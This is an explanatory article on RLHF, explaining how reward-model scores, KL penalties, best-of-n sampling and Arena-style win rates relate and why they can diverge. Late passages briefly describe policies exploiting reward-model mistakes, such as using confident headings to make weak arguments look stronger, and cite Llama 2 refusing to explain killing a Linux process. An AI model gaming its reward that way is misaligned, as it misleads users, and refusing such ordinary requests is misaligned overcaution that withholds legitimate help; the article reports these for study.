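# Optimising learned human preferences versus winning head-to-head comparisons between chatbots

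## How chatbots are trained on preferences and compared

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers people like. Much of this training uses human preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers use many such judgments to train the model to give the kind of answers people choose. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

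Developers also use preferences to test whether the training worked. They show a person or an automated judge an answer from their chatbot and one from another developer's, ask which is better, and count how often theirs wins. Preferences are therefore used both to build the score that training tries to raise and to judge the finished chatbot. A chatbot with a higher score often wins more comparisons, but the score can also rise while the share of wins stays flat or drops. Finding where the two diverge requires following the whole process, from the preference labels used in training to the votes in the final comparison.

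### Preference data

Preference data consists of records, each with a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer somebody preferred. Developers collect judgements because judging answers is far easier than writing them, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. Many requests also have no correct answer, such as Lambert's example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish.

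People record preferences in different ways. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so they had to favour one answer in every comparison. The public voting site Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie. Lambert reports that almost everyone who trains on such data discards the strength of each preference and keeps only "chosen" and "rejected". Developers can also create some pairs without human annotators. For a mathematics problem, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", they can generate one answer with the instruction and one without it, then check by code which complies.

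The number of people behind the labels varies even more. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the voting site, compares the site's records with a well-known training set from Anthropic. The Anthropic set holds 338,704 conversations from 143 people, while the voting site had gathered 243,329 from 90,051 people by January 2024.

### The reward model

A pile of comparisons cannot score an answer that nobody has compared yet. For that, developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Learning such numbers from pairs takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

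P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the given prompt, and the logistic function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

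Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, on average, over the preference data:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The logarithm is the natural one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test for reward models, writes the same loss as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))). Both forms equal the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice.

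In one example, an annotator compares two answers to a question about getting red wine out of a carpet and prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model currently scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. The gap is 1.2, the implied probability that A wins is 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. Had the annotator preferred B, the gap would have been −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. A training step raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability that the preferred answer wins. This adjustment is about three times as large when the rejected answer has the higher score (0.77) as when the preferred answer does (0.23). It never quite reaches zero. If later steps widen the gap to 3, the loss falls to 0.05, and a wider gap would lower it further.

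Developers more often quote reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so the wine-stain pair counts as one correct answer whether the gap is 1.2 or 3. Accuracy also depends on how the test is designed. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena and left out every comparison voters had called a tie. In most of Malik and colleagues' test, the reward model has to pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

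### Training the policy

The chatbot being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. In RLHF, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers. No person needs to look at the answers, because the reward model stands in for the annotators. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, therefore calls the reward model's score the proxy reward and describes it as at best correlated with how good the chatbot is.

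Developers rarely let the policy chase this score without restraint. They keep a frozen copy of the model from which the training started, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

maximise: average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The average is over the prompts and the answers the policy generates. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, one divides the policy's probability for each answer it generates by the reference model's probability for the same answer, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers the reference model would rarely produce.

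The number β controls how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each of them 50%, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Under the policy that maximises the objective, each answer's probability is its reference-model probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

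| β | Probability of the better-scoring answer | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | about 1 | 0.69 |

A large penalty β keeps the policy near its starting point but reduces the reward it obtains. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a policy trained with a small β will almost never give the lower-scoring one. Lambert adds that a larger β can mean more training steps are needed to move the policy the same distance.

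Two other methods use the same ingredients. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its logistic loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. In best-of-n, the chatbot generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Frick and colleagues, for instance, drew up to 32 answers per prompt. This method doesn't change the policy's weights, but it requires n times as much generation for every question.

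A rising proxy reward shows only that the reward model gives the new answers higher scores. To check whether the answers improved by some other standard, researchers use a gold reward, a score that they treat as the true preference within the experiment. It often comes from a larger reward model that is not used to train the policy. Lambert describes a simpler setup from a 2022 Anthropic experiment, in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other for checking. In mathematics and programming, the gold reward can be correctness, which a program can verify. A gold reward that comes from a model still only approximates human preferences, but the policy has not been trained directly to maximise it.

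### Win rate

Public evaluations of chatbots usually report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons a chatbot wins against a named opponent on a given set of prompts and with a given judge. A tie counts as half a win.

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

How ties are counted can change which chatbot appears to be ahead. If a chatbot wins 48 comparisons out of 100, loses 32 and ties 20, its win rate is 58% when each tie counts as half a win. Leaving out the ties raises the rate to 60%, while keeping them in the total but counting only outright wins lowers it to 48%, which looks like a defeat. The method has varied even on a single platform. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) left ties out when they tabulated how often each model beat each other model in *Chatbot Arena*, the post that launched the platform. By December of that year, the platform's team was counting a tie as half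 a win and half a loss, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that ran the platform.

Changing the opponent affects the win rate much more. Based on the ratings in that December update, GPT-4-Turbo, then the leader, would be expected to win about 59% of comparisons with the second-placed model and 76% with the last-placed one. A win rate against the reference model, which has not had the preference training, should therefore not be used in place of a win rate against a rival's post-trained model, which its developers have already tuned to follow instructions and please users.

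Rankings depend on the prompts used because chatbots have different strengths. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-on-one chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the prompts in these battles lean towards longer queries, harder problems and coding. Arena warned that some scores would shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

The judge may be a paid annotator, a volunteer or another language model, each with its own biases. It may also be a reward model. Arena launched such a system, AutoEval, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. The model scores both answers in a pair, and AutoEval converts the gap between the scores into a fractional vote, much as the Bradley–Terry formula would. For models released after April 2026, past the cut-off of the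 training data, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human one. Arena labels these scores as provisional until enough people have voted.

### From blind votes to ratings

Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It combines the votes into one rating per chatbot, because a table of every pairwise win rate among hundreds of chatbots would be unreadable and mostly empty.

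A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can keep talking to both before voting for one or, in the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast when they already know the names do not count towards the ranking.

Arena first computed Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which updates both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve, but most chatbots do not change between battles, and Arena has the full record of votes. In December 2023, LMSYS therefore switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. Reward models use the same formula, but they score each answer, while Arena gives each chatbot a single score for all its answers to all users.

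A logistic regression finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It weights each vote by the inverse of how often the site chose that pairing, so that frequent pairings do not dominate. Suppose chatbot A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A has never faced C. The odds in each pairing are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies them, giving A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a predicted win rate of 69%. Zheng and colleagues compared the early Elo ratings with actual pairwise results and found that the ratings predicted win rates "relatively well".

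For display, the site stretches the scores onto the chess scale. With a scale factor of 400 and a base of 10, as the encyclopedia article *Bradley–Terry model* notes, the model is equivalent to Elo, and a gap in ratings converts to a win rate like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

For a lead of 38 points the exponent is −38/400, or −0.095. Ten to that power is 0.80, and 1/1.80 is about 55%.

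| Rating lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 38 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gaps near the top are small. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) rested on 9,241,799 votes and ranked 427 models. Its leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, stood at 1,527, seven points above the runner-up and 26 above the model in tenth place. A 26-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. (Where the fit includes extra terms for the style of answers, as it does on the site's style-controlled leaderboards, the conversion describes answers of equal style.)

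Detecting differences this small takes many votes. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000, according to the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If two chatbots were compared with each other 1,000 times, the 95% margin of error on the win rate would be about three percentage points, or roughly 22 rating points. That is enough to establish a 38-point lead, but a seven-point lead would take closer to 10,000 comparisons.

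A gap between two chatbots' ratings can be hard to interpret even when there are many votes. In 2023 LMSYS found the March version of GPT-4 rated at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which implies that the March version would win about 57% of comparisons between them. Users may have preferred the March version, but the gap may also have come from differences in how the votes were collected. The site had retired the March version in the summer, so it had faced different opponents, and the visitors and their prompts may have changed too. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect new votes, and it was still doing well after the first thousand.

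### From the loss to the leaderboard

Frick and colleagues hold that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it leads to a good chatbot. Running that test means training a whole new chatbot and then collecting votes on it, which is too slow and expensive to do for every candidate. Developers therefore steer by measurements they can take earlier, and hope that an improvement in each one carries over to the next:

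reward-model loss → reward-model accuracy → proxy reward → gold reward → win rate against another post-trained model

Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and uses the term "objective mismatch" for the general problem, in which a training stage improves the quantity it optimises but not the quantity people care about. This can happen at any link in the chain.

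## Average reward and win rate are different quantities

When a chatbot's proxy reward rises and its win rate doesn't, the reward model may be giving high scores to answers that people dislike. But average reward and win rate can also diverge when every score is right and the proxy reward equals the gold reward. Training raises the average score, but a leaderboard reports how often a chatbot wins, and an answer that beats its opponent by nine points gets hardly more votes than one that wins by four.

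The examples below assume a perfect reward model, meaning that the Bradley–Terry formula converts its scores into the true probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. Where noted, they use a simpler judge who always picks the higher-scoring answer.

### More reward, fewer wins

Suppose a policy and its opponent answer the same prompt, and at first every answer from either one scores 1. The policy's average reward is 1, and it wins half its comparisons. After training, a fifth of the policy's answers score 10 and the rest score 0, while the opponent's answers still score 1. The policy's average reward has doubled to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, but it now wins only a fifth of its comparisons.

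An answer that scores 10 beats the opponent with probability σ(9), which is over 99.9%. An answer that scores 0 wins with probability σ(−1), or 26.9%. The new win rate is therefore

0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.2689 = 0.415.

The policy's win rate has fallen from 50% to about 41.5%. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average rewards alone, 2 for the policy and 1 for the opponent, would have predicted 73%. With a judge who always picks the higher-scoring response, the win rate falls further, from 50% to 20%.

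A reversal like this requires some answers to get worse. If, on every prompt, training left the policy at least as likely as before to exceed any given score, neither its average reward nor its win rate against any opponent could fall. In the example, a few answers became superb while many became slightly worse, and the average doesn't show those losses.

### What average reward measures

Average reward does have an exact meaning in terms of winning. If an answer wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B are simply r(A) − r(B). Averaging over the answers that the policy and the opponent generate gives

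average log-odds of winning = average reward of the policy − average reward of the opponent.

Training the policy does not change the last term, so a policy that maximises average reward also maximises its average log-odds of winning, whoever the opponent is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in a few lines in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In the first example, the average log-odds rose from 0 to 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1, the same increase as in the average reward.

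Win rate averages the probabilities instead, and a point of reward changes a probability by very different amounts depending on where it lands.

| Lead over the opponent | Chance of winning | Chance with one more point | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 percentage points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2 |

All four improvements add the same amount to average reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that an objective built on log-odds gives small increases in an already high chance of winning as much weight as larger increases around 50%, which they say may be undesirable.

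Suppose a policy leads its opponent by 3 points on half the prompts and trails by 2 on the other half. Its mean margin is 0.5, and its win rate is 53.6%, the average of 95.3% and 11.9%. If training then increases the 3-point leads to 6 points and leaves the other prompts unchanged, the mean margin rises to 2.0, but the win rate rises only to 55.8%, because the policy was already winning nearly all comparisons on the prompts where it improved.

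If the same three points had gone to the losing prompts, raising their margin from −2 to +1, the mean margin would also have reached 2.0, but the win rate would have been 84.2%. Raising the losing prompts by just one point, to −1, gives a win rate of 61.1%, which is still higher than the rate from adding all three points to the winning prompts. Average reward is the same whichever group gains the three points. The policy will improve wherever points are easiest to gain, which may well be on the prompts it already handles best.

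### The case for win rate

Average reward and win rate are both averages over comparisons, so preferring one to the other needs a reason. To find one, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which kinds of evaluation can be based on preference data. The evaluator picks a distribution of prompts, a policy and an opponent, and the judge supplies the probability of preferring one answer to another. Zhang and Ranganath call an evaluation "grounded" if the way it turns these inputs into a number meets two conditions.

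The preference-consistency condition covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the policy and its opponent each give one fixed answer. The evaluation must then equal h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer and h is some strictly increasing function. Without this condition, a policy could score highly even if people reject its only answer.

Prevalence-consistency requires that if a policy behaves like model 1 on 70% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 30%, its score is 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and for mixtures of opponents, so each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur.

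Only one kind of formula satisfies both conditions:

evaluation = average of h(probability that the policy's answer beats the opponent's).

The average runs over the prompts, the policy's answers and the opponent's answers. This is because a policy with many possible answers is a mixture of policies that each give one answer, and prompts and opponents can be split in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces any evaluation to a weighted sum of single-answer contests, and preference-consistency sets the value of each contest to h(p). If h(p) = p, the result is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the whole family "h-win rate".

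Policy ranking accuracy doesn't belong to that family, because researchers compute it on a fixed set of answer pairs, and the policy might rarely write any of those answers.

Where the Bradley–Terry model holds, average reward is an h-win rate up to a constant, because the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a strictly increasing function of p. The theorem therefore does not settle the choice between average reward and the ordinary win rate. It does show that average reward's status as an h-win rate depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. If people's preferences do not fit that model, the average of the scores is no longer an average of a quantity based on win probabilities.

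*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a more direct reason to distrust average scores. It assumes that the judge prefers whichever answer has the higher reward. Comparisons then show only the order of the answers, so any other set of scores with the same order fits the data equally well. In the first example, changing the score of 10 to 3 preserves the order but lowers the trained policy's average from 2 to 0.6, below the 1 it started with. Its win rate under this judge is 20% with either set of scores.

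This argument is much weaker if judges disagree with one another in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. How often people choose one answer over another then determines the size of the gap between their scores as well as which score is higher. Against an opponent's score of 1, a score of 3 would mean winning 88% of the time and a score of 10 would mean winning almost always, so the two scores would not be interchangeable. Learning large gaps from votes is still hard. An answer with a three-point lead loses about one comparison in 21. With a six-point lead it loses about one in 400, and with a nine-point lead about one in 8,000, so a few dozen votes cannot distinguish between those two leads.

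Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the data needed to learn such rewards grows exponentially with the largest reward. They call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct" and prefer to measure a policy by its win rate. That seems right, at least for the top of the scale, because large leads contribute most to average reward but are the hardest to estimate from votes.

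### Whether the conditions are compulsory

Nothing forces a developer to accept Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, and there are ordinary reasons for turning some of them down.

Requiring a policy's mark to be the average of its answers' marks rules out special concern for bad answers. A company might judge a medical chatbot by its worst answer in a thousand, but when a chatbot switches at random between two models, its worst answer is not the average of their worst answers. Averaging also ignores variety. Two chatbots that each repeat a single joke may be equally dull, but one that alternates between the two jokes is less dull. Averaging across prompts similarly neglects the worst-served group of users, since a large gain for English speakers can outweigh a loss for everybody else.

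Preference-consistency also uses the same function h for every prompt, so a 70% chance of being preferred counts the same whether the user wants a limerick or a drug dose. The evaluator can still give serious prompts more weight by choosing the distribution of prompts, but no choice of weights will help if people prefer the wrong dose. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what follows from preference data alone. A developer who can check correctness with a program, or who has recorded how strong annotators' preferences were, has additional information.

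Arena's ratings fail the mixture condition. A chatbot that beats an opponent 90% of the time is rated 382 points above it, and one that beats the same opponent half the time is rated equal to it. A chatbot that answered like each of them half the time would win 70% of the time, which puts it 147 points ahead, although the average of the two leads is 191. This matters little with one opponent, because the rating still rises whenever the win rate does, but it matters more with several.

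The conditions fit the purpose of counting how often a judge would choose one chatbot over another. This is also the purpose of a head-to-head leaderboard, where every vote counts once. For such a leaderboard, h(p) = p is the natural choice because it matches how the site counts votes.

### Beating the starting model and beating a rival

Average reward ranks policies in the same order regardless of opponent, but win rate is defined only against a specific opponent. Best-of-n sampling shows how much the choice of opponent matters.

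Assume a perfect scorer and a judge who always picks the higher-scoring answer. Best-of-n makes its n draws from the reference model, and the opponent is a single draw from the same model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain the result by imagining n + 1 draws, with n going to best-of-n and one to the opponent. Every draw has the same chance of being the highest, so best-of-n holds the winner n times out of n + 1:

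win rate over the reference model = n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper limit, and that ties can bring the win rate below it. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-4 finds the good answer 15 times in 16, but the opponent also gives it half the time, so they often tie and the win rate is 72% instead of 80%. More draws can't raise it above 75%. The formula is close to exact for longer answers, because the shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability of the model's most likely answer. That probability is usually small, since a chatbot seldom writes the same paragraph twice.

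Now change the opponent to one whose answer always sits at the 95th percentile of the reference model's scores. Only one draw in twenty from the reference model is better. Best-of-n loses when all n draws fall short, so

win rate over the stronger opponent = 1 − 0.95^n.

| n | Win rate over the reference model | Win rate over the 95th-percentile opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 18.5% |
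| 14 | 93% | 51% |
| 16 | 94% | 56% |
| 32 | 97% | 81% |

With four draws, the policy wins four out of five comparisons against the reference model it came from but loses more than four out of five against the stronger opponent. It needs 14 draws to win more than half of its comparisons against that opponent. The two win rates also rise at different points. Going from 16 draws to 32 adds three percentage points against the reference model and about 25 against the stronger opponent.

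A rival's post-trained model is much more like the second opponent than the first. An 80% win rate over the starting model shows that training improved the model by the judge's standard, but not that it can compete with a rival. The same best-of-4 policy wins 18.5% of the time if the rival's answers sit at the 95th percentile of the reference model's scores, and 59% of the time if they sit at the 80th. Only a test against the rival can show how often the policy beats it.

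Much of the theory in this area concerns the easier opponent, the reference model. Gui and colleagues and Beirami and colleagues both define win rate against it. Sriraman and Block also start with this definition, though they point out that benchmarks such as AlpacaEval use a strong opponent like GPT-4. They extend their results to other opponents only by assuming that the opponent is suitably close to the reference model.

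### Ratings depend on the pool

Changing the opponent can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots. In the first example, the original policy always scores 1, while the trained policy scores many 0s and occasional 10s. We can call these the steady and erratic chatbots, and add a strong chatbot that always scores 5.

| Opponent | Steady policy's win rate | Erratic policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
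| Always scores 1 | 50% | 41.5% |
| Always scores 5 | 1.8% | 20.4% |

The steady policy is the better choice against the weak opponent. Against the strong one, it has almost no chance, while the erratic policy wins whenever it produces a 10 and almost never otherwise. The policies are the same in both matchups, and the scores are perfectly accurate.

The three chatbots have a clear order, since the strong one beats both others and the steady one beats the erratic one 58.5% of the time. But no set of Bradley–Terry ratings can reproduce all three win rates. Ratings that match the strong chatbot's win rate against the steady one, and the steady one's against the erratic one, imply that the erratic chatbot beats the strong one 1.3% of the time, when it actually wins 20.4%. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for every pair of answers here but not for the chatbots, because each chatbot's win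 rate averages over answers with different scores.

The best-fitting ratings therefore depend on which other chatbots are in the pool. If the pool contains only the steady and erratic policies, the steady one leads by 60 points on the chess scale. If the strong chatbot is added and every pair has the same number of battles, the erratic policy leads by about 5 points, because its good results against the strong chatbot outweigh its losing record against the steady policy.

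Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) found the same problem in games in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. In their example, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. The fitted scores can rank player 2 first, even though player 1 beats both opponents. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that estimated ratings also depend on who plays whom when there are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The steady and erratic policies show that ratings can shift with the pool even without a cycle.

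*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for real chatbots. The researchers compared 22 chatbots on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark that normally compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent, and used five language models as judges. They first ranked the chatbots from comparisons between all possible pairs, over 850,000 judgments in total. They then used each chatbot in turn as the sole opponent and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the full one.

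With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and the worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22. The ranking produced with Gemma as the opponent had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, where 1 means identical order, compared with 0.818 for o3. Of the 231 pairs of chatbots, about 5 were in the wrong order with Gemma and about 21 with o3. Agreement with Arena's human ranking was lower for every opponent, which is unsurprising when the judge is a language model, and it varied more, from 0.581 down to 0.324 for o3.

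The reason is similar to the one for the flat stretch at the top of the best-of-n table. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other chatbot, so those prompts didn't show which of the others was better. Very weak opponents also reveal little, because almost every chatbot beats them. Even with o3 Mini, the opponent that separated the chatbots most often, two given chatbots received different verdicts on only 61% of prompts on average. With o3, the figure was 45%.

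Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to reliably detect a small edge, with one chatbot doing better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. It takes 617 such prompts, or about 1,372 in all when o3 is the opponent, but the benchmark has only 750. They recommend a mid-level opponent for ranking many chatbots and a direct comparison when there are only two or three. A developer who wants to know whether a new model beats one particular rival should compare the two directly, because a mid-level opponent is chosen to separate many models and results against it may reveal little about that contest.

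### Where the two objectives agree

A good defence of average reward is that the policy in the first example had clearly not finished training. Some of its answers scored 10, so with more training it could have learned to give such answers every time. Its average reward would then have been 10 and its win rate over 99.9%.

Zhang and Ranganath prove more generally that, under the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards and no KL penalty, every h-win rate has the same optimum, which is to give only the highest-scoring answers to each prompt. An answer with the top score has the best chance against any answer an opponent might give, so the optimum doesn't depend on the opponent either. Average reward has the same optimum, so a developer who could reach it would have no reason to prefer training on one quantity over the other.

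*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) claims that the policy with the highest reward is "fundamentally divergent" from the policy most likely to win. Its explanation relies on preferences that a Bradley–Terry model cannot capture and on the influence of the reference model. Without either, the two policies are the same, so the claim holds only when at least one is present.

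Real training stops well short of the optimum that the two objectives share. A chatbot has limited capacity and uses one set of weights for every prompt, so a change that improves coding answers may make some poems worse. Developers also have a fixed budget of computing time. Two objectives with the same optimum can still rank policies short of it differently, as with the changes to the policy that had leads of 3 and deficits of 2. Adding three points on the winning prompts raised average reward by the same amount as adding three on the losing prompts, but the first change gave a win rate of 55.8% and the second gave 84.2%.

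The KL penalty gives the two objectives different optimal policies, so they lead to different models even if training succeeds completely. For average reward, as before, the best policy weights the reference model's answers by e^(reward/β). Gui and colleagues derive the best policy for win rate over the reference model, which weights those answers by e^(c × Q). Here Q is the answer's quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher, and c is a constant that depends on how much divergence the developer allows. Under the win-rate policy, an answer at the 99th percentile gets the same weight whether its reward is half a point or ten points above the typical answer's.

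The effect appears in a small example with two prompts, where the reference model has two equally likely answers to each. The answers score 10 and 0 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. The judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, β is 2, and the KL divergence is averaged over the two prompts.

| Policy | Better answer, first prompt | Better answer, second prompt | Average reward | KL divergence | Win rate over the reference model |
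|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises penalised reward | 99.3% | 62.2% | 5.28 | 0.34 | 65.4% |
| Maximises win rate at the same divergence | 88.8% | 88.8% | 4.88 | 0.34 | 69.4% |

The policy trained on reward uses nearly all of its allowed divergence on the first prompt, where it can gain ten points. The policy trained on win rate divides its divergence evenly between the two prompts, because a win on either is worth the same. It earns less reward but wins more often. With a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in win rate shrinks from four percentage points to about one, because a one-point lead no longer guarantees a win and improving on the second prompt therefore raises the win rate less.

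Lowering β would bring both policies closer to the shared optimum, but it would also weaken a restraint that developers imposed deliberately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point to the extreme case where people always prefer one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between the two answers is then infinite, so the policy that maximises penalised reward never gives the rejected answer, however large β is. Win probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect when a policy maximises win rate instead.

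The choice of objective can decide which method looks best. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n is almost optimal for beating the reference model. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time with a KL divergence of about 0.64, and by their formula no policy could win more than 80.4% at that divergence. Huang and colleagues had earlier analysed best-of-n by expected reward and found it suboptimal, so they proposed a more complicated version that penalises answers the reference model would rarely give. Sriraman and Block instead measured win rate, and judged the reward model by how often it orders pairs correctly rather than by the size of its errors. Under those assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the more complicated version can do arbitrarily worse. The two results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

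In practice the choice of h may matter less than it does in these comparisons of ideal policies. Zhang and Ranganath trained models on several versions of the objective, and no version consistently did best. How well the optimisation had worked predicted the final win rate better than the choice of version did.

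## Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better chatbot

A developer who picks the more accurate of two reward models assumes that it will train the better chatbot. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue that RLHF depends on several such assumptions and that nobody had shown them to be true. They treat the failure of these assumptions as a single problem, which they call objective mismatch.

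The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Developers train the predictor to predict the next step accurately, but they judge the system by whether it completes its task. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that better one-step predictions did not always lead to better control. For example, a walking robot's predictor could be accurate on most of its data but wrong about the few positions from which the robot falls over.

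In RLHF, the reward model takes the predictor's place. The problem is harder because a chatbot's conversations don't provide a true reward to check the system against, as a robot's task usually does.

Lambert and Calandra describe three links that can fail:

- **Reward model and policy.** Developers assume that training will pass on what the reward model has learned about preferences without also exploiting its mistakes.
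- **Reward model and evaluation.** They assume that the preference data reflect what the final evaluation will measure.
- **Policy and evaluation.** They assume that a rising reward during training means better results afterwards. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the problem but is the easiest place to see it.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its evidence is mostly examples of faulty chatbot behaviour, such as the Llama 2 chatbot's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Mismatch could cause such a refusal, but so could preference data that reward too much caution.

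Researchers have since tested all three links, at least on small models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025) and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained policies with a range of reward models and measured the effect on a gold reward. Shang and colleagues also measured win rates, so both links to evaluation can be checked. Frick and colleagues tested reward models against human votes, in an experiment covered in the next section. The theory accompanying this work identifies four reasons why accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model.

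### Accuracy on somebody else's answers

A reward model's accuracy is an average over the answer pairs in a test set, and other models usually wrote those answers. But during training, the reward model scores only answers from the chatbot being trained.

Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of ordinary pairs of answers correctly but overrates confident headings. When one answer uses such headings to make a weak argument look stronger, the model ranks only 30% of pairs correctly. If these pairs make up 5% of the test set, its accuracy there is 87%. If they make up 80% of the pairs a trained policy produces, its accuracy on that policy's pairs is 42%. Training is likely to make such pairs more common, because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

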